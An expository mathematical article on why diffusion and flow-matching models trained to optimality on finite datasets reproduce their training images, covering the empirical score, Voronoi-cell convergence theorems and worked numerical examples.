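# Memorisation in diffusion and flow models trained on finite datasets, and regularisation against it

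## How does a diffusion model learn from a finite dataset?

A diffusion model generates new data, most often images, by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. Developers build one by adding noise to a collection of real examples and training a neural network to recover the originals. Commercial image generators such as DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and Imagen use this method, and researchers have also applied it to audio and video. Flow matching, a related method used in some of the leading image and video generators, trains the network to predict the velocity that carries noise to data.

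Memorisation is the generation of near-exact copies of training examples. It matters because training sets contain private photographs and copyrighted work. A short calculation with Gaussian distributions predicts that a perfectly trained model would only generate copies of its training examples.

### Adding noise and running it backwards

To a diffusion model an image is a point in $\mathbb{R}^d$, with one coordinate for each pixel and colour channel, so a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has $d = 3072$. The training images come from an unknown distribution $p_0$, the population distribution. The forward process takes an image $x_0$ from it and adds noise over a time $t$ that runs from 0 to $T$. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, put the earlier versions of this idea into one framework by describing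 the process with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which is a differential equation with a random kick at every instant. In the notation of Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models*, it reads

$$dx = -\tfrac12\beta(t)\,x\,dt + \sqrt{g(t)}\,dW .$$

Here $W$ is Brownian motion, whose increments over a short time $dt$ are independent Gaussians with variance $dt$. The first term shrinks the image towards the origin at a rate set by $\beta$, and the second adds noise at a rate set by $g$. Because the equation is linear in $x$, the noisy image at time $t$ has a Gaussian law:

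$$x(t)\,|\,x_0 \sim \mathcal N\big(m(t)x_0,\ \sigma^2(t) I\big),\qquad m(t)=e^{-\frac12\int_0^t\beta(s)ds},\qquad \sigma^2(t)=\int_0^t \Big(\frac{m(t)}{m(r)}\Big)^2 g(r)\,dr .$$

We can therefore noise an image $x_0$ by drawing a standard Gaussian vector $\eta$ and computing $m(t)x_0+\sigma(t)\eta$, without simulating the equation. Here $\sigma(t)$ is the noise level.

Two schedules are widely used. The variance-exploding schedule sets $\beta=0$, so $m(t)=1$ and the image keeps its scale while the noise grows. With $g(t)=2t$, the noise level is $\sigma(t)=t$. The variance-preserving schedule sets $\beta=g$, so the image shrinks as the noise grows. With both equal to 1, $m(t)=e^{-t/2}$ and $\sigma^2(t)=1-e^{-t}$, hence $m^2+\sigma^2=1$, and data that start with unit variance keep it throughout. The two schedules are closely related, since dividing a variance-preserving $x(t)$ by $m(t)$ gives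 $x_0+(\sigma/m)\eta$, which is a variance-exploding image at noise level $\sigma/m$. Under either schedule, the distribution at time $T$ is practically a known Gaussian, which a computer can sample directly.

Generation means going the other way, and for that the sampler needs the score. Write $p(x,t)$ for the density of the noised images at time $t$. The score is the gradient $\nabla_x\log p(x,t)$, a vector at each point $x$ that gives the direction in which noised images become denser most quickly. It has a plain interpretation. The density is the average of the Gaussians $p(x,t|x_0)$ over all clean images $x_0$ drawn from $p_0$, and the gradient of each Gaussian is $-\frac{x-m(t)x_0}{\sigma^2(t)}$ times the Gaussian itself. Differentiating inside the average and dividing by $p(x,t)$ gives

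$$\nabla_x\log p(x,t)=\frac{m(t)\,D(x,t)-x}{\sigma^2(t)},\qquad D(x,t)=\mathbb E[x_0\,|\,x(t)=x].$$

The denoiser $D$ returns the average of all the clean images that could have led to the noisy image $x$, each weighted by its probability given $x$. The denoiser and the score can each be computed from the other.

Song and colleagues took from Anderson (1982) the result that the reverse of a diffusion process is again a diffusion process. Started from noise at time $T$ and run back to 0, the equation

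$$dx=\Big[-\tfrac12\beta(t)x-g(t)\nabla_x\log p(x,t)\Big]dt+\sqrt{g(t)}\,dB$$

has the same distribution at every time as the forward process ($B$ is Brownian motion in reversed time). There is also a version with no randomness after the starting point, the probability flow ODE or sampling ODE:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-\tfrac12\beta(t)x-\tfrac12 g(t)\nabla_x\log p(x,t).$$

Dropping the noise and halving the score term leaves the distribution at every moment unchanged, although individual paths look quite different. The noise changes the density $p$ at the rate $\frac g2\Delta p$, where $\Delta$ is the Laplacian. Since $\Delta p=\nabla\cdot(p\,\nabla\log p)$, a deterministic velocity of $-\frac g2\nabla\log p$ would change the density at the same rate. Baptista and colleagues point out that the SDE and the ODE belong to a family in which, for any noise strength $\alpha_2\ge 0$ (a factor multiplying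 $g$ in the noise term), a coefficient of $\frac12(1+\alpha_2)$ on the score term gives the right distributions.

In practice, a sampler draws pure noise and denoises it through a decreasing sequence of noise levels (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022, *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*). This introduces errors because the starting Gaussian is not quite $p(\cdot,T)$, the steps have finite length, and many samplers stop at a small positive time. Baptista and colleagues consider all of these errors controllable, and regard the approximation of the score as the only uncontrolled source of error.

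### A loss that does not need the true score

The natural way to learn a function $s(x,t)$ that approximates the score would be to minimise the score matching loss

$$J(s)=\int_0^T\lambda(t)\,\mathbb E_{x\sim p(\cdot,t)}\big|s(x,t)-\nabla_x\log p(x,t)\big|^2dt ,$$

with $\lambda(t)>0$ a weighting chosen by the developer. This is no use as it stands, because it contains the unknown score. Denoising score matching replaces the unknown score with the score of the noise around one known image:

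$$J_0(s)=\int_0^T\lambda(t)\,\mathbb E_{x_0\sim p_0}\mathbb E_{x\sim p(\cdot,t|x_0)}\Big|s(x,t)+\frac{x-m(t)x_0}{\sigma^2(t)}\Big|^2dt .$$

The new target is usually wrong for any single image, since the noisy $x$ might have come from many others. It is right on average, and for a squared loss that suffices. To see this, expand both squares. The terms in $|s|^2$ agree, because averaging over $x_0$ and then over $x$ given $x_0$ is the same as averaging over $x$. The terms without $s$ do not depend on the function being learned. That leaves the cross terms, for which two uses of the identity $p\,\nabla\log p=\nabla p$ give

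$$\mathbb E_{x_0}\mathbb E_{x|x_0}\langle s,\nabla\log p(x,t|x_0)\rangle=\mathbb E_{x_0}\!\int\!\langle s,\nabla p(x,t|x_0)\rangle dx=\int\!\langle s,\nabla p(x,t)\rangle dx=\mathbb E_{x\sim p(\cdot,t)}\langle s,\nabla\log p(x,t)\rangle .$$

So $J(s)=J_0(s)-K$ with a constant $K$ that does not involve $s$, and the two losses have the same minimiser. (The argument needs $K$ to be finite, which the common weighting $\lambda=\sigma^2$ guarantees.)

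With that weighting, substituting $x=m(t)x_0+\sigma(t)\eta$ and writing $\tilde s=\sigma s$ turns the integrand into $|\tilde s(m(t)x_0+\sigma(t)\eta,\,t)+\eta|^2$. Each training step picks a training image $x_0$, a time $t$ and a noise vector $\eta$, combines them into $x$, and adjusts the network so that its output moves closer to $-\eta$. This target stays bounded in size as $t\to0$, which makes the optimisation easier. The score $s=\tilde s/\sigma$ does not stay bounded, because $\sigma(t)$ tends to zero.

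The loss $J_0$ also cannot fall below $K$, however good the network, because $J$ cannot be negative. The network cannot remove this remaining error because different pairs of image and noise can produce the same $x$, and any function of $x$ must give the same output for all of them. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, treat this lower bound as a basic difference from supervised learning, where a large network can often drive its training loss to zero.

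### The exact solution on a finite dataset

So far we have used the population distribution $p_0$, which is unknown in practice. A developer has only $N$ training images $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(N)}$, and so replaces $p_0$ with the empirical measure, the distribution that puts weight $1/N$ on each training image. Nearly all of machine learning similarly replaces a population average with a sample average, but for diffusion models this turns an intractable problem into one with an explicit solution.

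Fix a point $x$ and a time $t$. If $s$ may be any function at all, its value at $(x,t)$ has no influence on its values elsewhere, and one can minimise the loss separately for each pair. What remains is an ordinary least-squares problem for a single vector $s$:

$$\min_{s}\ \sum_{n=1}^N p(x,t|x^{(n)})\,\Big|s+\frac{x-m(t)x^{(n)}}{\sigma^2(t)}\Big|^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sum_n p(x,t|x^{(n)})\big(s+\frac{x-m(t)x^{(n)}}{\sigma^2(t)}\big)=0$, and solving for $s$ gives the empirical score

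$$s^N(x,t)=\frac{m(t)\sum_n w_n(x,t)\,x^{(n)}-x}{\sigma^2(t)},\qquad w_n(x,t)=\frac{\exp\!\big(-|x-m(t)x^{(n)}|^2/2\sigma^2(t)\big)}{\sum_{\ell}\exp\!\big(-|x-m(t)x^{(\ell)}|^2/2\sigma^2(t)\big)} .$$

The weights are positive and sum to one. They are computed with a softmax, which exponentiates each number in a list and divides by the total. The numbers here are minus the squared distances from $x$ to the (shrunken) training images, divided by $2\sigma^2(t)$. Bayes' rule gives the same formula. If someone picks one of the $N$ training images at random and noises it into $x$, then $w_n$ is the probability that they picked image $n$, and $\sum_n w_n x^{(n)}$ is the posterior mean, which is how *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) interprets the result. The empirical denoiser therefore averages over only the $N$ training images, rather than over every image that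 could exist, as the population denoiser does.

This minimiser does not depend on the weighting $\lambda$, although reweighting the noise levels does change what a real network of limited size learns. A larger dataset adds training points to the solution but does not change its form.

The density behind the formula is that of the noised training set, a mixture of $N$ equal Gaussians. Under the variance-exploding schedule, it is exactly a kernel density estimate, which places a bump of width $\sigma(t)$ on each data point and adds the bumps up. Users of kernel density estimates choose a width large enough to fill the gaps between data points, whereas a diffusion sampler with the empirical score reduces it to zero.

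At low noise levels, a noisy training image lies close to its original and far from all other training images. The minimiser of the training loss can therefore identify the original and subtract it from the noisy image to recover the noise almost exactly, which brings the noise-prediction loss close to zero. For a smooth population density, the loss at these levels stays near one per coordinate, the loss for a predictor with no information about the noise, because a tiny displacement of an unknown image is nearly impossible to detect. A model can thus lower its training loss by recognising individual training images.

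### The same structure in flow matching

Flow matching reaches the same place with fewer preliminaries. Time now runs from noise at $t=0$ to data at $t=1$. Draw a noise vector $z$ and a data point $y$ independently and join them by a straight line, $x_t=(1-t)z+ty$. A particle on that line moves with constant velocity $y-z$, and the training loss is the average of $|v(x_t,t)-(y-z)|^2$. Many lines pass through the same point, and the best prediction at $x$ is again a conditional average. Since $z=(x-ty)/(1-t)$ on any line through $x$ at time $t$, the velocity $y-z$ equals $(y-x)/(1-t)$, and with the empirical measure in place of the population the average becomes

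$$v_N(x,t)=\frac{1}{1-t}\big(m_N(x,t)-x\big).$$

Here $m_N(x,t)$ is a weighted average of the training points, $\sum_i w_i(x,t)\,x^{(i)}$, and the weights are the softmax of $-|x-tx^{(i)}|^2/\big(2(1-t)^2\big)$. *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching* (Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues, 2025) describes this velocity as a weighted average of the $N$ directions from $x$ to the training points.

The weights are the ones from the diffusion model with $m(t)=t$ and $\sigma(t)=1-t$. Ruthotto and Treister (2026), in *Explicit Regularization for Flow Matching*, make the correspondence exact: under $v_N$ the rescaled point $x_t/t$ follows the kernel density estimate of the training data with bandwidth $(1-t)/t$, which shrinks to zero as $t\to1$. They also split the loss at each time $t$ as

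$$\ell_t(v)=\|v-v_N\|^2+\ell_t(v_N),$$

with the norm averaged over the noised training data. This is the flow matching version of the constant $K$. Minimising the empirical loss means approaching $v_N$, and every reduction in training loss at a given time is a reduction in the distance to it.

### Three training points on a line

The weights can be computed by hand in a one-dimensional example with training points at $-2$, $0$ and $3$. The variance-exploding schedule sets $m=1$, so if the sampler is at $x=1$, its squared distances to these points are 9, 1 and 4. The denominator $2\sigma^2$ is 50 at a high noise level, $\sigma=5$, and 0.5 at a low one, $\sigma=0.5$.

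| Training point | Squared distance from $x=1$ | Exponential at $\sigma=5$ | Weight at $\sigma=5$ | Exponential at $\sigma=0.5$ | Weight at $\sigma=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-2$ | 9 | $e^{-0.18}=0.835$ | 0.305 | $e^{-18}\approx 0.00000002$ | 0.0000001 |
| $0$ | 1 | $e^{-0.02}=0.980$ | 0.358 | $e^{-2}=0.135$ | 0.9975 |
| $3$ | 4 | $e^{-0.08}=0.923$ | 0.337 | $e^{-8}=0.0003$ | 0.0025 |

At the high noise level, the three weights are almost equal. The weighted average is $-2(0.305)+3(0.337)\approx0.40$, close to the unweighted mean of the data, $0.33$. The score is $(0.40-1)/25\approx-0.024$, so the sampler moves slowly towards the middle of the dataset. At the low noise level, the point at 0 has 99.75% of the weight, the average is 0.007, and the score is $(0.007-1)/0.25\approx-3.97$. This score is more than 160 times as strong and directs the sampler almost exactly towards the training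 point at 0.

The switch is abrupt because the weights depend exponentially on $1/\sigma^2$. At $\sigma=0.5$, the point at 3 has the second-largest weight, which is $e^{-6}$ times the largest, or about 1/400 of it. At $\sigma=0.25$, the ratio falls to $e^{-24}$, or about $4\times10^{-11}$.

Flow matching gives the same table. The bandwidth $(1-t)/t$ equals 0.5 at $t=2/3$, where $x=1$ corresponds to $x_t=2/3$. The training points contract to $-4/3$, $0$ and $2$. Dividing their squared distances from $x_t$ by $2(1-t)^2=2/9$ gives 18, 2 and 8, as before. The velocity is $(0.007-0.667)/(1/3)\approx-1.98$, again towards the training point at 0.

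### The best fit and the models people use

As the noise goes to zero, the weighted average converges to the nearest training point. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) therefore describes sampling with the exact empirical solution as nearest-neighbour retrieval from the training set, which means that the model that minimises the loss only copies training images. However, in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a standard model on the 50,000 small photographs of CIFAR-10 and found no copies among 10,000 generated images. With only 1,000 training images and much longer training, over 90% of the output was copied.

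These counts depend on how a copy is defined. Gu and colleagues use a rule from Yoon and others, which counts a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. An image at distances 2 and 10 counts, but one at distances 8 and 10 does not. The rule misses copies of pictures that occur twice in the training set, because both distances are then equally small. Marion and Wu instead count an image as memorised when its similarity to some training image exceeds 0.6 in a feature space designed for detecting copies, so percentages from the two studies are not directly comparable.

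Overfitting is broader than memorisation. A model overfits when it matches the training objective more closely than the population objective, and it can do so without copying anything. If a training set happens to contain too many dark pictures and the model generates new pictures that are also dark too often, it has overfitted without memorising.

A model that doesn't copy its training data can still fail to generalise. Marion and Wu distinguish novelty (the samples are not copies of training data) from fidelity (the samples follow the population distribution), and generalisation requires both. A model that outputs pure noise has perfect novelty but no fidelity, while one that copies its training images has, on their account, high fidelity but no novelty. However, a copying model's fidelity depends on how it is measured. Ruthotto and Treister use the total variation distance to the population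 distribution, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions can assign to the same event. By that measure, a copying model is at the maximum distance of one, because a continuous population distribution assigns the $N$ training points a total probability of zero.

A large image classifier can fit every training label and still label new images well, but a diffusion model that fully minimises its training objective can only reproduce its training data. With an unlimited network and unlimited training time, a developer would end up with a model that returns random training examples. The models in use mostly don't do this, so something in the network, its training or the sampler must keep them away from the minimiser. Anything that has this effect is regularisation, which is explicit if the developer adds it on purpose and implicit if it is a side effect of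 training.

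## Why does the sampling equation end at a training point?

For a fixed $x$, the empirical denoiser tends to the training image nearest $x$ as the noise level falls to zero. But the sampler moves $x$ as the noise level falls, and the nearest image can change along the way, so this limit does not determine where a trajectory ends.

If the starting points follow the noised training set exactly, then the samples at each later time follow the mixture of $N$ Gaussians, which shrinks onto the training points. This describes the samples as a whole, so a single trajectory could still keep moving. *Elucidating Flow Matching ODE Dynamics via Data Geometry and Denoisers* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this possibility with a trajectory that winds around the data without settling down. Ruling this out requires following individual trajectories, which Baptista and colleagues do by dividing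 space into regions around the training points.

### Voronoi cells and the limit theorem

The Voronoi cell of a training point $x^{(n)}$ is the set of points that are closer to it than to any other training point:

$$V_n=\big\{x:\ |x-x^{(n)}|<|x-x^{(\ell)}|\ \text{ for all }\ell\neq n\big\}.$$

The points equidistant from two training points form a hyperplane that bisects the segment between them at a right angle. Each cell is therefore convex with flat faces, and may extend to infinity. The cells and their boundaries fill the whole space and form the Voronoi diagram of the dataset. For the training points $-2$, $0$ and $3$ on a line, the boundaries are at $-1$ and $1.5$.

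A limit point of a trajectory is a point that the trajectory approaches arbitrarily closely at a sequence of times tending to zero. (A trajectory that oscillated for ever could have several.) Theorem 4.3 of Baptista and colleagues concerns the sampling ODE with the empirical score for $N$ distinct training points, under either the variance-exploding or the variance-preserving schedule. From every starting point the equation has a unique solution for all $t>0$, and the solution stays bounded. Each of its limit points is either a training point or a point on the boundary of a Voronoi cell. If a limit point lies inside a cell, it is that cell's training point, the whole trajectory converges to it, and for some constant $K$

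$$|x(t)-x^{(n)}|\le K\,\sigma(t)\qquad\text{as } t\to0.$$

The only new images that the sampler could produce are therefore those on the boundaries, at equal distance from two or more training images.

### The proof

Take the variance-exploding schedule, and write $x_N(x,t)=\sum_n w_n(x,t)\,x^{(n)}$ for the output of the empirical denoiser. The sampling ODE is then

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\frac{g(t)}{2\sigma^2(t)}\big(x-x_N(x,t)\big).$$

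Since $g$ is the derivative of $\sigma^2$, the factor in front is the derivative of $\ln\sigma$. Baptista and colleagues therefore measure time by $s=-\ln\sigma(t)$ (here $s$ is a time, not the score). With $y(s)=x(t)$ and $y_N$ for the same weighted average on the new clock, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dy}{ds}=-\big(y-y_N(y,s)\big),\qquad w_n\ \propto\ \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12 e^{2s}\,|y-x^{(n)}|^2\Big).$$

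The noise schedule no longer appears in the equation. With time measured by $s$, the sampler always moves towards $y_N$ at a speed equal to its distance from $y_N$. If $y_N$ were fixed, this distance would halve every time the noise level $\sigma$ halved. Each halving adds $\ln 2\approx0.69$ to $s$, and $\sigma$ reaches zero only at $s=\infty$, so the sampler has unlimited time to approach $y_N$.

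Rescaling by $m(t)$ turns the variance-preserving schedule into the variance-exploding one, and the same equation then holds. Wan and colleagues prove this for every schedule in which the signal and the noise each change monotonically, including the usual flow-matching schedules.

The sampling trajectory is bounded. The point $y_N$ is an average of training points with positive weights, so its distance from the origin is at most $R$, the largest $|x^{(n)}|$. Hence $\frac{d|y|}{ds}\le R-|y|$. A sampler outside the ball of radius $R$ therefore moves inwards, and its distance from the ball decays at least as fast as $e^{-s}$. A bounded trajectory has at least one limit point, and the rest of the proof locates it.

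Suppose that a limit point lies inside the cell of $x^{(n)}$. Near the boundary of the cell, two training points have similar weights, so the proof works in a slightly shrunken cell. For a small $\delta>0$, let $V_{n,\delta}$ be the set of points with

$$|y-x^{(n)}|^2<|y-x^{(\ell)}|^2-\delta^2\quad\text{for all }\ell\ne n .$$

This moves the face between $x^{(n)}$ and $x^{(\ell)}$ inwards by $\delta^2/(2|x^{(n)}-x^{(\ell)}|)$. In the shrunken cell, the ratio of any other weight to $w_n$ is the exponential of a difference of squared distances divided by $2\sigma^2$, and this difference exceeds $\delta^2$. So

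$$w_\ell<e^{-\delta^2/2\sigma^2},\qquad w_n>\frac{1}{1+(N-1)\,e^{-\delta^2/2\sigma^2}} .$$

For 50,000 training images, the size of CIFAR-10, the bound guarantees that $w_n$ is at least 0.06 at $\sigma=\delta/4$, 0.84 at $\sigma=\delta/5$ and 0.999 at $\sigma=\delta/6$. The bound rises towards 1 as $\sigma$ falls below roughly $\delta/\sqrt{2\ln N}$. This threshold depends only weakly on the number of images, $N$, and a dataset a hundred times as large would lower it by less than a fifth.

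The next step shows that a trajectory in the shrunken cell cannot leave it at late times. To leave, it would have to cross one of the faces, say the one towards $x^{(\ell)}$. Expanding the squares at a point $y$ on this face gives

$$\big\langle x^{(n)}-y,\ x^{(n)}-x^{(\ell)}\big\rangle=\tfrac12\big(|x^{(n)}-x^{(\ell)}|^2-\delta^2\big),$$

which is positive as long as $\delta$ is smaller than the least distance between two training points. A step from $y$ towards $x^{(n)}$ therefore goes into the cell. The sampler's actual velocity is $y_N-y$, which differs from $x^{(n)}-y$ by $y_N-x^{(n)}$. By the bound on the weights, the length of this difference is at most $(N-1)D\,e^{-\delta^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $D$ is the largest distance between training points. Once the noise is low enough, the difference is too small to reverse the direction, and the velocity points inwards on every face. Baptista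 (2026), in *Dynamics and Memorization Behaviour of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, gives this step the title "Dynamics Get Trapped".

A trajectory with a limit point inside the cell returns to the shrunken cell at arbitrarily late times, if $\delta$ is small enough. One of these times falls after the velocity has turned inwards everywhere, and from then on the trajectory stays. Its equation is now nearly linear:

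$$\frac{d}{ds}\big(y-x^{(n)}\big)=-\big(y-x^{(n)}\big)+\big(y_N-x^{(n)}\big).$$

Multiplying by $e^s$ shows that $e^s(y-x^{(n)})$ changes at the rate $e^s(y_N-x^{(n)})$. This rate has size at most $(N-1)D\,e^s\exp(-\frac12\delta^2e^{2s})$, whose integral up to $s=\infty$ is finite. So $e^s(y-x^{(n)})$ converges to a fixed vector $v$, and $|y-x^{(n)}|\le Ke^{-s}=K\sigma(t)$. For images, the sample late in sampling is therefore a training image plus a fixed pattern $v$ whose strength falls in proportion to the noise level.

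The argument fails if the limit point lies on a boundary, where at least two training points are tied for nearest. Their weights can stay comparable indefinitely, so $y_N$ need not approach any single one of them.

### A trajectory can change cells before it settles

A trajectory is sure to stay in one Voronoi cell only late in sampling. Earlier, when the noise is high, it moves toward the mean of the dataset and can cross cell boundaries on the way.

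The training points $-2$, $0$ and $3$ illustrate the size of the effect. A sampler at $x=2$ when $\sigma=5$ is in the cell of the point at 3, but the weighted average there is 0.57, so the sampler moves down. In a numerical solution of the equation, it crosses the cell boundary at 1.5 when $\sigma$ is about 3.2, and it ends at 0.

On a line, one can work out every endpoint. Trajectories can't cross, because solutions are unique, so they keep their order. The equation also carries the noised training distribution exactly to the empirical measure, so the starting points that lead to each of the three training points must hold exactly one third of the noised distribution. At $\sigma=5$, all starting points between about $-2.02$ and $2.66$ therefore end at 0, although the Voronoi cell of 0 runs only from $-1$ to $1.5$. Even a sampler that is exactly on the training point $-2$ at this noise level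 ends at 0.

The nearest training image at the start of sampling is a poor predictor of which image the model finally copies. The proof gives a noise level below which trajectories inside a shrunken cell stay there, but it doesn't establish when a typical trajectory enters its final cell.

### Two training points

With training points at $+1$ and $-1$ and $\sigma(t)=t$, all of this fits in one line. The exponents of the two weights at $x$ differ by $\frac{(x+1)^2-(x-1)^2}{2t^2}=\frac{2x}{t^2}$, so the weighted average is $\tanh(x/t^2)$, and the sampling ODE is

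$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\frac{x-\tanh(x/t^2)}{t}.$$

At $x=0.3$ and $t=1$, the average is $\tanh(0.3)=0.291$ and the derivative is $0.009$. Sampling runs backwards in $t$, so the sampler moves very slightly down, towards the midpoint, even though $+1$ is the nearer training point. At the same $x$ with $t=0.5$, the average is $\tanh(1.2)=0.834$ and the derivative is $-1.07$, so the sampler moves up quickly. The direction at this $x$ therefore switches towards the nearer point somewhere between these two noise levels.

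Solving the equation from $x=0.3$ at $t=1$ gives the following trajectory.

| $t$ | $x$ | Weighted average | Distance to $+1$ | Distance divided by $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.291 | 0.700 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.956 | 0.525 | 1.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.736 | 1.000 | 0.264 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0.106 | 1.06 |

By $t=0.25$ the weighted average equals 1 to three decimals, and from then on the remaining distance is $1.06\,t$, which matches the theorem's rate $K\sigma(t)$ with $K=1.06$.

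A sampler at $x=0$ stays there, because the two weights are equal ($\tanh(0)=0$) and the derivative vanishes at every $t$. This point is on the boundary between the two cells and is not a training point. Baptista and colleagues give the same example in the plane, with the training points at equal distances from the origin on the horizontal axis. On the vertical axis the equation reduces to $dx/dt=x/t$, with the solution $x(t)=x(T)\,t/T$. Every trajectory that starts on that axis therefore ends at the origin, so the boundary case of their theorem does occur.

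The boundary at $x=0$ is also very unstable. For small $x$, $\tanh(x/t^2)$ is approximately $x/t^2$. Solving the equation with this approximation shows that a small displacement from 0 grows by the factor $t\,e^{(1/t^2-1)/2}$ between $t=1$ and a smaller $t$. This factor is 2.2 at $t=0.5$, about 450 at $t=0.25$ and about 33,000 at $t=0.2$. A sampler that starts a millionth away from the boundary still ends at a training point.

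### Twenty points in the plane

Baptista and colleagues illustrated the theorem with 20 training points drawn from a standard Gaussian in the plane. They used the variance-exploding schedule with $g(t)=10^t$ and $T=1$, which makes the initial noise level about 2. They plotted four trajectories from random starts over the Voronoi diagram, and all four ended at training points. The trajectories first moved towards the bulk of the data because many points influenced them at once. Once one training point's weight dominated, the trajectory went straight to that point, sometimes with a visible change of direction. For 30 independent trajectories, the distance to the endpoint fell in proportion to $\sigma(t)$, at a rate that did not depend on the start.

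In another experiment, two or four training points lay at equal distances from the origin, and trajectories started all around a surrounding square. Most ended at training points. Those that started exactly on a separating hyperplane stayed on it, and with four points the computed trajectories could end halfway between two neighbouring training points.

These results led to the conjecture that a Gaussian starting point leads to a training point with probability one. The experiments are consistent with this but could not have established it. If one start in twenty led to a boundary, 30 random starts would still all miss the boundaries about a fifth of the time. Whether any starts lead to a boundary matters for memorisation, because a limit there would be a new image that blends two or more training images.

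### Boundary limits have probability zero

Liu and Zuazua (2025) proved the conjecture in *A PDE Perspective on Generative Diffusion Models*. They work with the heat flow, in which the density of the noised data satisfies $\partial_t p=\Delta p$. This is the variance-exploding schedule with $\sigma^2(t)=2t$, and the sampling ODE is $dx/dt=-\nabla\log p(x,t)$. Their Theorem 3.7 shows that trajectories converge to a training point from all starting points except a set of zero volume. Along each of these convergent trajectories, the distance to the training point is at most $C\sqrt t$, a bound that is again proportional to the noise level. A Gaussian gives zero probability to any set of zero volume, so a random Gaussian start leads to a training point with probability one. The conclusion holds for every schedule, since they all lead to the same equation in $s$.

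Liu and Zuazua show that the average trajectory has finite length. This avoids having to prove that boundaries repel trajectories, as they do in the two-point example. Such a proof would be laborious with many training points in many dimensions, because a trajectory can cross boundaries repeatedly and several boundaries can meet at one point.

They first let the starting point follow the noised training distribution $p(\cdot,T)$ instead of a Gaussian. The sampler then follows $p(\cdot,t)$ at every later time, and its speed is the size of the score. The score at $x$ is the average of $(x^{(n)}-x)/2t$ over the training images that could have led to $x$. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, and the mean squared distance between a noised image and its original is the variance of the noise, $2td$. Therefore

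$$\mathbb E\,|\nabla\log p(x(t),t)|^2\le\frac{2td}{4t^2}=\frac{d}{2t}.$$

The mean speed is at most the square root of this, and integrating it over time bounds the mean length of a trajectory:

$$\mathbb E\,[\text{length}]\le\int_0^T\sqrt{\frac{d}{2t}}\,dt=\sqrt{2dT}=\sqrt d\,\sigma(T).$$

The speed may tend to infinity as $t\to0$, but no faster than $1/\sqrt t$, which has a finite integral. The bound $\sqrt d\,\sigma(T)$ equals the root-mean-square size of the noise at time $T$, so on average a trajectory is no longer than the size of the noise it removes.

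If the mean length is finite, then almost every trajectory has finite length. A path of finite length can't oscillate forever, so it converges to a single point. If the starting point is drawn from $p(\cdot,T)$, the distribution of the endpoint is the limit of $p(\cdot,t)$ as $t\to0$, which is the empirical measure. This measure puts all its probability on the training points, so the endpoint is a training point with probability one.

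The proof still has to replace $p(\cdot,T)$ with the Gaussian that a real sampler uses. The density $p(x,T)$ is positive everywhere, so any set with probability zero under it has zero volume, and therefore probability zero under any Gaussian. The proof uses the Voronoi cells only after this step. Since the trajectory converges to a training point, it eventually enters that point's shrunken cell, and an argument like that of Baptista and colleagues gives the convergence rate.

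For the exceptional starts, Liu and Zuazua report that every limit point lies in the convex hull of its own nearest training points (the smallest convex set that contains them). The midpoint of two neighbours satisfies this if no third training point is nearer, but most boundary points do not. Each group of nearest points allows at most one such endpoint, so a finite dataset has only finitely many exceptional endpoints, although a whole hyperplane of starts can lead to one of them.

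The finite-length argument applies to any data distribution in a bounded region, not just to isolated points. It shows that almost every trajectory ends in the support of the distribution, which is the smallest closed set with probability one. Liu and Zuazua illustrate this with a distribution on a figure-eight curve. Trajectories return to the curve when they follow the exact score of the whole distribution, and to the sampled points when they follow the empirical score of a finite sample from the curve. A developer would want the sampler to end in the support if the score came from the population distribution, but with the empirical score the support consists of the $N$ training images.

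### Random noise during sampling does not prevent copying

The theorems so far concern the deterministic sampling ODE. Many samplers add fresh noise at each step, and one might hope that this keeps them away from the training points. Liu and Zuazua show that it doesn't if the score is the exact empirical score. Their Theorem 3.1 covers the whole family of samplers that contains the ODE and the SDE, with any noise strength $\epsilon\ge0$ (the earlier $\alpha_2$). Setting $\epsilon=0$ gives the ODE, and $\epsilon=1$ gives the usual reverse SDE. The result is about the distribution of the samples and not about single trajectories. Let $v(t)$ be this distribution when the start is Gaussian. As $t\to0$, it converges to a limit $v_0$ that is concentrated on the training points, and

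$$W_2\big(v(t),v_0\big)\le C\sqrt t .$$

Here $W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the sampler stops at time $t$, the probability that its output is farther than $r$ from every training point is at most $C^2t/r^2$.

The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $v(t)$ from the noised training distribution $p$, which is the average of $\log(v/p)$ under $v(t)$. Both distributions evolve under the same equation, and running two distributions through the same random process can't make them easier to tell apart, so the divergence never increases during sampling. It is finite at the start, so it is finite at the end, when the noised training distribution has become the empirical measure. A distribution that put any probability outside the training set would have infinite KL divergence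 from the empirical measure, so $v_0$ must be concentrated on the training points.

### How often each training point appears

The empirical score makes samples converge to training points, but how often each point appears also depends on the distribution the sampler starts from. If that distribution is exactly $p(\cdot,T)$, each of the $N$ training points has probability $1/N$. A real sampler starts from a Gaussian that only approximates $p(\cdot,T)$, so the frequencies can differ from $1/N$.

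In an extreme case from Liu and Zuazua, the two training points are $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$, and all starting points for the ODE lie in the right half of the plane. By symmetry no trajectory crosses the vertical axis, so every sample ends at $(1,0)$.

With a Gaussian start every training point has a positive probability, and the error in the frequencies is limited. The total variation distance between $v_0$ and the empirical measure is at most the distance between the starting Gaussian and $p(\cdot,T)$. For $\epsilon=1$, Liu and Zuazua also find the probabilities explicitly. If the starting Gaussian has its centre at the origin and $\bar x$ is the mean of the training data, then a training point $x^{(n)}$ appears with probability

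$$\frac1N\left(1+\frac{\langle\bar x,\ \bar x-x^{(n)}\rangle}{\sigma^2(T)}+O\big(\sigma(T)^{-4}\big)\right).$$

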